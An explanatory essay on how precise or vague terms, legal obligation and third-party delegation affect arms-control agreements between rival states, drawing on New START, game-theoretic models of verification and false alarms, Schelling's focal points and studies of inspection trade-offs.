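# Precise and Flexible Terms in Agreements Between Rival States

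## What are precision, obligation and delegation in an agreement between states?

Rival states are states that expect to compete, and possibly to fight. They sign agreements with each other even though each would gain by breaking a limit that the other kept. From 1963 onwards the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited nuclear tests, missiles and warheads by treaty, and in recent years governments have begun to discuss limits on artificial intelligence. Whoever drafts such an agreement must choose between exact terms that the other side can check and broad terms that leave each side more freedom to act. Scholars of international relations analyse this choice using three properties of an agreement: its precision, the obligation it creates, and the authority it delegates to third parties.

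Russia has described limits on its nuclear weapons in both precise and flexible terms. The 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic arms, usually called New START, capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in all, deployed or not. It also specified that a missile's warheads equal the number of reentry vehicles on it (the casings that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere), and that a deployed bomber counts as one warhead whatever it could carry. New START expired on 5 February 2026. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) notes that it was the last US–Russian arms control agreement. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* treated both countries as free of the treaty's obligations and declared that Russia intended to act "responsibly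 and in a balanced manner" on the same weapons, in light of US military policy.

Suppose American officials had counted 1,600 deployed Russian warheads while the treaty was in force. They could have cited the article, the ceiling and the excess, and Russia would have had to dispute the count or explain it. If they counted the same number after the treaty expired, the United States could call the deployment irresponsible, and Russia could reply that it was a balanced response to American policy. The Russian wording supports that reply because it ties Russian conduct to what the United States does, but the American reading would also be consistent with the text.

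A promise that both sides sign can have the same weakness. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a set of Basic Principles. The two countries' UN ambassadors, Malik and Bush (1972), sent the text to the Security Council in *Letter dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*. The two powers undertook to "always exercise restraint" and recognised that efforts to gain "unilateral advantage" at the other's expense, directly or indirectly, were inconsistent with their aims. The document does not specify how large an advantage would count, or in what field. Its drafters knew that more precise terms were possible, since the two governments also concluded a treaty on anti-missile systems and an interim agreement on offensive arms at the same summit, and the Basic Principles provide for further "concrete agreements" of that kind.

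### The three scales

The standard vocabulary for these differences comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*. They define legalization as the degree to which an international arrangement has the features of law, and they measure it on three scales.

Obligation is how far a commitment binds its parties in law. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which makes an embassy's archives "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be", is near the top of the scale. Texts whose signatories disclaim any legal intent are at the bottom. The parties to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on European security, specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as an agreement under international law. Many treaties fall in between. The UN climate convention requires states to act on greenhouse gases, but only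 after considering their own development priorities, and the International Monetary Fund's articles ask members only to "endeavor" to follow certain policies.

If a binding duty is breached, the injured state can legally make a formal claim, seek reparation and take proportionate countermeasures. Under a non-binding text, it can only complain and apply political pressure. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether this difference matters much in practice where no strong court exists. As indirect evidence that it does, they note that states take great care over which form they use, which suggests that states at least believe the form matters.

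Precision is how exactly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. The most precise rules leave only small questions of meaning open to reasonable interpretation. Less precise rules leave states broad discretion, and the least precise are so vague that nobody can determine whether a state has complied. The ceilings in New START are among the most precise terms. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which calls on its parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, is much less precise, as is the promise of "high labor standards" in a side agreement to the North American trade pact.

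Lawyers make a related distinction between rules and standards. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule because the legislature has decided in advance what counts as a breach. A standard, such as "Do not drive recklessly", leaves a court to decide that afterwards from the facts of the case. Domestic law can rely on standards because courts gradually clarify their meaning through precedent.

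A precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 below normal. A sign reading "drive slowly" would bring them down to 40, but an exact limit of 55 would not slow them at all. A treaty can likewise set an exact ceiling above anything its parties planned to build.

Third-party delegation is the authority that states give to a court, agency or commission to interpret, monitor or apply their agreement. For disputes, it ranges from pure political bargaining through mediation and arbitration to courts with binding jurisdiction. For rule-making, it ranges from a forum for negotiation to a body that issues binding regulations. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) define delegation as two or more states giving an international body the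 authority to decide or act, and they include monitoring, agenda-setting, research and advice among the kinds of authority that states can grant. New START delegated very little. It set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission where the two governments discuss issues with each other, without a third party to rule on their disputes.

Rating each of the three scales as high or low gives eight combinations. The first five placements below come from Abbott and colleagues. The sixth comes from applying their tests to the declaration that the Chinese, Russian and US presidents issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

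| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Third-party delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original antitrust articles of the European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |
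| Shenzhen declaration (2026) | Low | Low | Low |

The Shenzhen declaration is low in precision, obligation and delegation. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The promised dialogue has no timetable. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin told journalists nobody would be forced to comply. The leaders also warned the International Criminal Court and similar bodies against abusing their jurisdiction, which is far from delegating authority to a third party.

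Precision, obligation and delegation can vary independently. The ozone convention of 1985 was binding but consisted mostly of general exhortations. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules on the same problem. Precision rose, while obligation stayed high and third-party delegation stayed low. In practice, though, a choice on one scale often affects another. Bradley and Kelley observe that high precision may be a sign of low third-party delegation, and the 1998 negotiations over the International Criminal Court illustrate why. The United States wanted to keep the court's authority narrow, so it pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions" of each crime, which would leave judges less to decide.

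"High" and "low" are crude ratings. Abbott and colleagues rate the Helsinki Final Act "high" on precision in their scheme, but elsewhere in the same article they call it only moderately precise.

Two labels summarise where an agreement falls on the scales. Hard law is high on all three, or at least on obligation and delegation to a third party. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations. Arms control treaties fit neither label well because they are binding and exact but have no judge. Abbott and colleagues regard them as still quite hard, though less legalized than trade law. The separate scales are therefore more informative than the labels for agreements between rivals. The framework deliberately leaves compliance out of its definitions so that researchers can ask whether more precise or more binding agreements change what states do.

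### Vague, general or both

A term may be imprecise in different ways. A vague term has an unclear boundary, while a general term covers many kinds of thing. The opposite of generality is specificity, where a rule names particular items, quantities or features. An ambiguous term has two or more separate meanings. For example, a limit on "tanks" at a naval port might refer to armoured vehicles or to fuel containers, and knowing which is meant resolves the ambiguity. Readers can agree on the meaning of a vague word such as "large" and still be unsure what it covers.

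The classic illustration is legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule forbidding vehicles in a public park. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) quotes Hart as saying that the rule plainly forbids an automobile, and then asking about bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. Hart concluded that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertainty around it, according to the summary in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008). Lon Fuller, who debated Hart, denied that a rule's language could ever determine a legal outcome by itself.

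The word "vehicle" is general and somewhat vague, but a term can have one property without the other. A ban on anything with wheels would be very general but fairly precise, since it clearly covers prams and roller skates. A ban on noisy motorcycles is specific about the machine but vague about the noise. A ban on disruptive objects is both general and vague. Article 24 protects diplomatic archives in general but precise terms, since it covers all of an embassy's documents wherever they are.

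A single promise can mix these properties. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a reported handshake deal between Washington and Moscow to do nothing drastic for six months after New START lapsed. The six-month period is exact, but the promise is general because it covers every kind of action, and vague because the two sides have not defined "drastic".

Abbott and colleagues put vagueness and generality on one scale and expect both to invite self-serving readings. But the difference between them may matter considerably to rivals. A vague term helps an accused state argue that the rule does not cover its conduct, whereas a general term can help the accuser argue that the rule covers something new, such as a weapon nobody had thought of.

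### What rivalry changes

Imprecise wording does less harm when a court can interpret it. The antitrust articles of the European Economic Community were loosely worded, and European judges and officials developed them into a detailed body of law. Rival states have no such court, because international courts generally depend on the consent of the states before them, and great powers rarely consent where their security is at stake. Abbott and colleagues note that in most areas of international relations, states themselves apply the imprecise norms that are supposed to govern their conduct.

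The parties also enforce the agreement themselves. A state that believes its rival has cheated can retaliate, suspend its own performance or leave. Agreements usually make it easy to leave. New START allowed either side to withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and only the withdrawing state could judge whether they had. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 rather than withdraw, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026), and the treaty expired three years later.

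Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power, conclude from this that legal constraints on states are weak or do not exist. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues ask in *Introduction* why governments would then spend so much effort on legal detail that has so little effect. For rivals, part of the answer may be that exact terms are useful even without a judge. Each side has to decide for itself when to retaliate, and a number gives it a definite standard for that decision.

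Judging compliance requires facts, and military capability is what states hide most carefully. Monitoring means collecting those facts, and verification means judging from them whether a party has kept to the agreed terms. A UN expert panel, quoted by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, described the whole process as collecting, collating and analysing information "in order to make a judgement" about compliance. Much of the information comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other instruments for watching another state from outside. For example, satellites can follow the movement of military equipment and seismic sensors can detect underground nuclear tests, according to Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Verification and implementation*.

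The United States and Russia have relied on national technical means for most of what they know about each other's compliance. Since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections to confirm what they learn this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). New START obliged each side not to interfere with the other's national technical means and not to conceal weapons in ways that impeded verification. It exempted cover and concealment practices at bases for land-based missiles, as well as shelters that protect weapons from the weather. According to the same report, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond, so a treaty could meet this standard even if some minor cheating went undetected.

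Good monitoring cannot make up for a vague term. An inspector can count the reentry vehicles at a base and compare the total with a declared figure, but even a year there would not let the inspector determine whether the base's owner had exercised restraint.

### Two meanings of delegation

In debates about artificial intelligence, "delegation" can also mean that a state or firm lets an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make. An agreement might both limit this AI delegation and use third-party delegation. For example, two governments could promise to keep AI systems out of nuclear launch decisions and appoint an outside inspectorate to check compliance.

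The wording of limits on delegating decisions to AI matters because a phrase such as "human control" leaves open how much a person must do, and a rival can seldom see from outside whether a person or a machine really made a decision. Leaders have so far tended to speak in broad terms. According to Reuters, Donald Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi Jinping had agreed that guardrails for AI were good.

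## Why do rivals want terms they can check?

A state keeps an agreement with a rival if it would lose more than it would gain by cheating. There is no court to impose that loss, so the other party has to. According to *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021), the basic punishment in arms control is to answer a violation with another violation or, more commonly, to withdraw from the treaty. This enforcement by reciprocity fails if the injured side does not notice the violation, and it does damage if a state retaliates against a rival that has done nothing wrong. The wording of a term affects both risks, and a simple model from game theory shows how much they matter.

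### Cheating and retaliation as a repeated game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by cheating, whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither cheats than if both do. An arms limit between rivals has roughly this structure. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one round, with A's payoff first.

| | B keeps the limit | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
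| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The worst outcome for either side is to keep to an arms limit while its rival arms. Vaynman explains in *Enemies in Agreement* that a state can lose more than it would have spent on weapons if it wrongly expects restraint and so fails to match a new threat.

If the rivals met only once, both would arm and get 1 each. But rivals usually face each other year after year, so each can respond next year to what happened this year. The simplest such strategy, which game theorists call a grim trigger, is to keep the limit until a violation is detected and then arm forever. If detection is perfect, a state that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 in one round, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on the state's discount factor, δ, which is the weight it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A government that expects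 to lose office soon, or doubts that the agreement will stay relevant, has a low δ.

Detection is never perfect, and loose wording makes it worse. To model this, suppose that after each round both sides see the same signal, which either indicates a violation or does not. Let p be the chance that it indicates a violation when a side has cheated, and q the chance that it does so when both have complied. A vague term lowers p because a cheat can argue that the term does not cover its conduct, and raises q because an accuser can argue that the term covers innocent conduct. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5–6*, solves a game of this kind for a business partnership, and the same method works here.

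It helps to measure every payoff by how far it exceeds the 1 that each side gets from mutual arming. Restraint is then worth 2 a round, cheating on a restrained rival is worth 4, and permanent arming is worth 0. Let W be the total discounted value of the agreement to one side while it is in force. If both comply, each gets 2 now, and the agreement survives into the next round with probability 1 − q:

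W = 2 + δ(1 − q)W, so W = 2 / (1 − δ(1 − q))

A side that cheats for one round gets 4 now, and the agreement survives only if the cheating goes unrecognised, which has probability 1 − p. Restraint is therefore the better choice if

W ≥ 4 + δ(1 − p)W

Substituting the value of W and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + p − 2q)

It is enough to check whether a state gains by cheating in a single round, because if it doesn't, it won't gain from any plan to cheat in more rounds either. The next table applies the condition to three cases.

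| Wording and detection | p | q | Lowest δ that sustains restraint | Average rounds before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detection | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | No false alarms |
| Precise term | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 50 |
| Vague term | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 5 |

The precise term works almost as well as perfect detection. A government with a discount factor of 0.7 would comply with it but would cheat on the vague term. Even if two governments were patient enough to comply with the vague term, their agreement would collapse after about five rounds on average, without either having cheated.

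These values of p and q are assumptions, but not unreasonable ones. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) reports that US intelligence in the 1970s called a 90 to 100 per cent chance of detecting a violation "high confidence" and a 10 to 50 per cent chance "low". The precise term's p is at the bottom of the high range, and the vague term's p is at the top of the low range.

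O'Neill objects to rating a system by its detection rate alone. An inspector who declared a violation every year, whatever the evidence, would never miss one, but the treaty would collapse. The condition above gives the same result, since the denominator is zero when p and q both equal 1, and no discount factor is high enough. Restraint is already impossible once q reaches half of p, because a side that expects a false alarm to end the agreement soon anyway has little to lose by cheating first. The threshold is half because the payoffs chosen here make cheating worth twice as much as restraint. If cheating were worth more than that, a lower rate of false alarms would rule out restraint.

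False alarms also limit how much better monitoring can help a vague term. Suppose new satellites raised p from 0.5 to 0.9 but left q at 0.2, because the two sides still disagreed about what the term allowed. The required discount factor would fall from 0.91 to 0.67, but the agreement would still last only five rounds on average. Only a lower q would make it last longer, and for a vague term that mostly requires clearer wording.

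If the condition holds in this model, neither side cheats, so both sides know that every alarm is false. They have to retaliate anyway, because a side that could count on forgiveness would start to cheat. O'Neill finds a similar tension in a model of a single inspection. A better verification system can leave the inspecting government less sure how to interpret suspicious evidence, because it knows that its rival is very unlikely to risk cheating under such a system. He concludes that governments should judge a system by how well it deters violations and avoids false accusations, rather than by how certain it leaves them.

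### Milder punishments

States usually respond to a violation less severely than by arming permanently. Egel and Vaynman point out that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived after the Soviet Union violated it with a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and that the two governments negotiated new treaties before they had settled the matter.

Wolitzky analyses a more tolerant version of the trigger, in which the players respond to a bad signal with permanent punishment only some of the time. A punishment of limited length works equally well. Milder punishment does not help impatient governments, since it deters cheating only if the discount factor already meets the condition above. But it makes the agreement more valuable to patient ones. With the payoffs used here, the best average payoff per round that either side can get from such a strategy is

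3 − 2q / (p − q)

This comes to 2.95 for the precise term and 1.67 for the vague one, compared with 3 for unbroken restraint and 1 for an arms race. Under the vague term, the rivals therefore lose about two-thirds of the possible gain from cooperation. More patience does not reduce this loss, because δ does not appear in the formula.

The loss comes from long and frequent punishment. With a discount factor of 0.95, two rounds of arming after each alarm are enough to deter cheating under the precise term. The vague term requires 15 rounds, because so many violations go unnoticed that the punishment for each recognised one has to be much more severe. It also produces an alarm about every five rounds while both sides are complying, so the rivals would spend most of their time punishing each other when neither had cheated.

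### When each side reads the term for itself

The model's least realistic assumption is that both sides see the same signal. In practice each government interprets the evidence and the text separately, and has reasons to do so in its own favour. Suppose B deploys a weapon that a vague term might or might not prohibit. B considers the weapon permitted, but A considers it a violation and arms in response. Because B believes it has complied, it treats A's response as the first violation and retaliates. The two sides now disagree about who broke the agreement, and neither can treat the other's arming as a limited, temporary penalty.

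If both sides complied and each judged separately whether a violation had occurred, with the false-alarm rates used above, exactly one of them would see a violation in 32 per cent of rounds under the vague term and 4 per cent under the precise term. Self-serving interpretation would presumably widen the gap, since a vague term leaves more room for it.

Disagreement can undermine restraint even where each side's judgement is very accurate. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, shows this with a two-period game. The players first choose whether to cooperate, then try to coordinate on either a good or a bad outcome, which represents their future relations. If their private signals about each other's first choice are independent, both players cheat in the first period of any strict equilibrium, meaning one in which each player has a single best choice. A player who expects the other to cooperate will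 treat a bad signal as a mistake and can't infer from it what the other player has seen. The player therefore has no reason to act on the signal, so cheating goes unpunished. Cooperation survives when the signals are accurate and nearly always agree.

More complicated strategies can restore cooperation when signals are independent, although Wolitzky regards some of them as delicate and notes doubts about how realistic others are. The result suggests that rivals need a term to be accurate, and that each also needs to be confident the other will read the evidence the same way. A number with an agreed counting rule provides much of that confidence.

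Existing distrust makes the problem worse. O'Neill shows that two reasonable observers can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence if they start with different beliefs. After an alarm under the precise term, an official who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the rival was cheating should raise that estimate to 83 per cent, and one who thought it was 50 per cent should raise it to 98 per cent. Both would probably favour a response. After an alarm under the vague term, the estimates should be only 22 and 71 per cent, so the officials would disagree about whether a violation was likely.

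The model leaves out other things that matter to rivals. It allows only full compliance or full violation, whereas real cheating can be slight or gradual. It assumes that monitoring has no drawbacks, although inspections can expose military secrets. It also assumes that a victim can always retaliate effectively. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, notes that reciprocity may fail if today's gains change the balance of power, because the injured side may later be too weak to punish cheating. In that case even a very precise term would not be enough to deter it.

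### Conspicuous lines

Rivals have sometimes kept to limits that they never wrote down. The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) explains this by the need to coordinate expectations. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends in turn on what the other expects of it. People solve this problem by settling on an option that stands out to everyone, which game theorists now call a focal point. If two people have to divide $100 without communicating, they can both choose an equal split because it is the most obvious division.

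His main military example is poison gas, which Germany and the Western Allies did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. The two sides might have adopted partial limits, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for defenders or only after a warning, and some of these might have been fairer. But each would have raised questions about how much gas, where and in what circumstances. Both sides could arrive at "no gas" without discussion because it raised no such questions.

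Schelling also thought that conspicuous lines make it easier to stop a retreat. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can fall back to 50 and hold there, but one who falls back to 49 will look ready to concede more. An army can likewise retreat to a river without seeming likely to retreat further. A limit that differs only in degree from nearby limits offers no such stopping place, so Schelling concluded that tacit agreements need terms that are "qualitatively distinguishable" from the alternatives.

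This argument supports simple terms, but not necessarily numerical ones. The limits Schelling saw in the Korean War included a river, a coastline and the distinction between atomic and all other weapons, none of which is a quantity. He thought a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to stabilise than a line between using them and not using them. Some numbers are conspicuous too, such as zero, an equal share or a round figure. But New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads was a less obvious stopping place than 1,500 or 1,600. It was precise because negotiators had written it down along with rules for counting. Rivals who cannot negotiate such rules, or expect to dispute them, may do better with a qualitative line.

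A rival cannot always check a conspicuous term. "No nuclear tests" is as simple as "no gas", but according to Fearon the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over a comprehensive ban for six years. They could not agree on how many on-site inspections the Soviet Union would accept or how inspectors would conduct them. In 1963 they settled for a ban that left out underground tests. This ban was slightly less simple, but it was still qualitative, and each side could easily tell if the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere. A term that is both conspicuous and easy to check should have a high p and a low q without much inspection.

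Both sides still need a reason to respect a clear line. Nearly all the European countries that fought in the war had accepted the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. But a passage quoted in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* describes the restraint on gas as "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use". On this view, the protocol gave both sides a limit they could choose to keep, and they kept it because they feared retaliation.

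The evidence for focal points in rivalry is suggestive at best. Schelling relied on informal questionnaires with small samples and on historical cases that he interpreted afterwards. He acknowledged that his analysis could not predict how often tacit limits would succeed. In an interview with the American Economic Association, the economist Robert Sugden suggested that each superpower may have tacitly yielded to the other within the other's sphere of influence, citing American inaction over Hungary in 1956 and the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis. But fear of war alone could explain both events.

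### Why exact terms are harder to agree

Rivals have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it. They can choose from many possible ceilings and counting rules, and each side prefers those that constrain it less. Fearon argues that research on cooperation had concentrated on enforcement and neglected this bargaining problem. His argument is the main challenge to the view that patient rivals should find exact agreements easy.

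His model has two stages. Two states hold out for different versions of a deal, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives way. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen version, with a grim trigger to enforce it. Greater patience makes cheating less attractive in the second stage, as in the model above, but it also makes each state hold out longer in the first. A patient government places more value on the decades it expects to live under a better deal, and it loses less by waiting another year.

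In the equilibria where delay occurs, the expected time to agreement is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

Here x − y is how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal than from the other, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without a deal, and r is the rate at which both discount the future. A low r corresponds to a high δ. In Fearon's example, x − y is 1, each state loses 5 a year without a deal, and r is 10 per cent a year, which gives an average delay of one year. If r falls to 1 per cent, the average delay rises to ten years. If r stays at 10 per cent but each state's annual loss falls from 5 to 1, the average delay rises to five years.

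Exact terms are likely to make this problem worse because they settle who gives up what. Two governments can sign a promise of "restraint" while expecting to do different things, so they have little to argue about. To agree on a ceiling of 1,550 warheads, they have to decide which weapons count and whose forces must shrink.

Fearon's account of the first strategic arms talks, which ended in 1972, fits this pattern. Satellites had largely solved the monitoring problem by then, and the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count, what levels to allow each side, and how many anti-missile systems to permit and where. Fearon also interprets the arms race of the 1950s as a standoff over terms. In a 1955 memo, the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not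 give up this bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon uses, instead concludes that most American officials in this period preferred an arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached, in which case hard bargaining could not have delayed a deal.

One weakness of the theory is that its model offers the states only two possible deals, whereas real negotiators can usually propose a compromise. Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when compromise is possible. In some models the states agree at once, while in others long delays remain because each side holds out to prove that it is tough. He also did not test the effect of patience systematically, because it is hard to measure how much governments discount the future.

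Fearon also offers a different explanation for vague agreements. If two states expect that they could not monitor or enforce any deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously. They may then sign something vague for political purposes, or not negotiate at all. Vague wording could therefore result from poor prospects for enforcement as well as cause them. This complicates any statistical comparison of precise and vague treaties, because states may choose precise terms mainly where they already expect to comply.

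The two effects of patience should dominate in different conditions. Enforcement is the main obstacle where monitoring is poor or governments are too impatient to resist cheating. In those cases, a longer time horizon or a clearer term can make an unworkable agreement workable. Once the discount factor is comfortably above the threshold, which is only 0.54 for the precise term, more patience does little for enforcement but still prolongs the bargaining. Bargaining should then be the main obstacle, especially if the terms will last for decades, the versions on offer differ greatly in whom they favour, and neither side suffers much without a deal. A fixed and fairly short duration should make agreement easier because there is less to gain by holding out. A focal point should also help, as Fearon accepts, because an obvious line leaves less to argue about.

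How long a precise term is worth waiting for depends heavily on how often the rivals would wrongly accuse each other under a vague one. The payoffs above allow a rough estimate. Suppose two governments with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 could either sign the vague term today or race for some years and then sign the precise one. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.2, the vague term is so poor that the precise one would be worth a wait of about 21 years. If the vague term produced false alarms only 5 per cent of the time, the precise one would be worth a wait of less than two years.

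## How much inspection can rivals accept?

An exact limit is of little use if nobody can observe what it counts. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads still applied after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, but American inspectors were no longer visiting Russian bases to count warheads. The US government could conclude only that Russia may have exceeded the limit "by a small number during portions of 2024", according to an assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

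Rivals could avoid this by admitting as many inspectors as the count requires. They seldom do, because an inspector who counts warheads can also learn how a base is guarded, how ready its forces are and what else is kept there.

### Too little and too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem as bargaining between two states. State A worries that state B will arm. In each round, A either starts a conflict (a war or an arms race) or offers B a settlement of their disputes. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still try to arm in secret, which costs something and succeeds only sometimes. A may detect the attempt with its own satellites and spies, more likely so if B is open.

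Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds with force or weapons of its own. A deal saves both sides these costs, and A can use the saving to reward B for restraint. B will not cheat in secret if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance that one round of arming succeeds, and k is its cost. S is the total value the deal saves, and G is how much better B would do once armed than if A caught and punished it. τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The left-hand side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating, either because A detects the attempt or because the new weapons become obvious. The right-hand side is what B expects to gain. Coe and Vaynman call the need for a high enough τ the transparency requirement.

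If A's satellites and spies meet the requirement, the two states can make a "closed" deal without inspections. Otherwise B has to accept inspections. If inspections had no military drawback, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because under perfect monitoring a state that cheated would do no better than one that armed openly without a deal.

But A can also learn from monitoring how to fight B more effectively. Past some level of openness, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and B would rather shut the inspectors out and arm. The security requirement is to keep openness below this level. If adequate monitoring requires more openness than that, no deal is possible.

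The range can close quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let δ be 0.95 and the disputed issues be worth 20 in total over all future rounds. A conflict now would give A 12 and B 6, but B would get 12 if it had already armed. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.2 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. A deal without inspections would require A to detect at least 37 per cent of attempts, but its satellites detect only 10 per cent. Inspections can raise that figure, but each extra 10 percentage points of detection also shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A.

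| Value shifted to A per extra 10 points | Lowest adequate detection | Highest safe detection | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 46% | 60% | Yes, within a narrow range |
| 0.3 | 53% | 44% | No |

In all three cases, the deal fails once inspections improve A's prospects in a conflict by more than about 8 per cent, from 12 to 13. The lowest adequate level of inspection also increases with each row of the table. When A is stronger, it has to receive more under the deal, which leaves less to reward B.

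Coe and Vaynman's model assumes there are no false alarms. They note that false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, so vague wording, which makes false alarms more likely, would further narrow the range of inspection that rivals can accept.

### Iraq, Britain and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. The first concerned Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm the suspension from outside, since Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear and biological work before. Convincing inspections had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also protected him. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier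 inspection teams. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would otherwise have accepted full inspections and that the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about inspections is well supported. The claim about the war assumes that verified disarmament would have satisfied Washington, which is less certain given US efforts to remove Saddam.

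Between the world wars, the great powers failed to limit armies and air forces. They knew that inspectors could check such limits because Allied inspectors had already done so in Germany. But the British Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and inspections would have shown France how weak that guarantee was. The same powers did limit large warships, which spies and newspaper readers could count without inspections.

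The third case is the Cold War. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" because the missiles were small and mobile, and satellites could not track them reliably. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States proposed inspections at only one production plant, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

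This is the most persuasive of the three cases, because the weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev took power between the two rounds, so the plan was not the only difference. The arms races in the three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though the trade-off may have caused only part of that spending.

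### Silos and fermenters

The trade-off is much worse for some weapons than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain this by a technology's distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A rival needs to inspect more when the uses are hard to distinguish, and each inspection reveals more about the inspected state when the technology is highly integrated.

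A missile silo is large, stays in one place and looks nothing like a civilian launch pad, so a satellite can count silos without anyone entering the country. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. To find out which, an inspector has to enter the plant, where the owner may have valuable trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

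To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and checked the list against arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. Several technologies changed character over time, so the list covers 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on each property and wrote a case study of any attempts at control.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
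|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles from 1970. Agreements with various kinds of monitoring. | 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology. Almost no agreements. |

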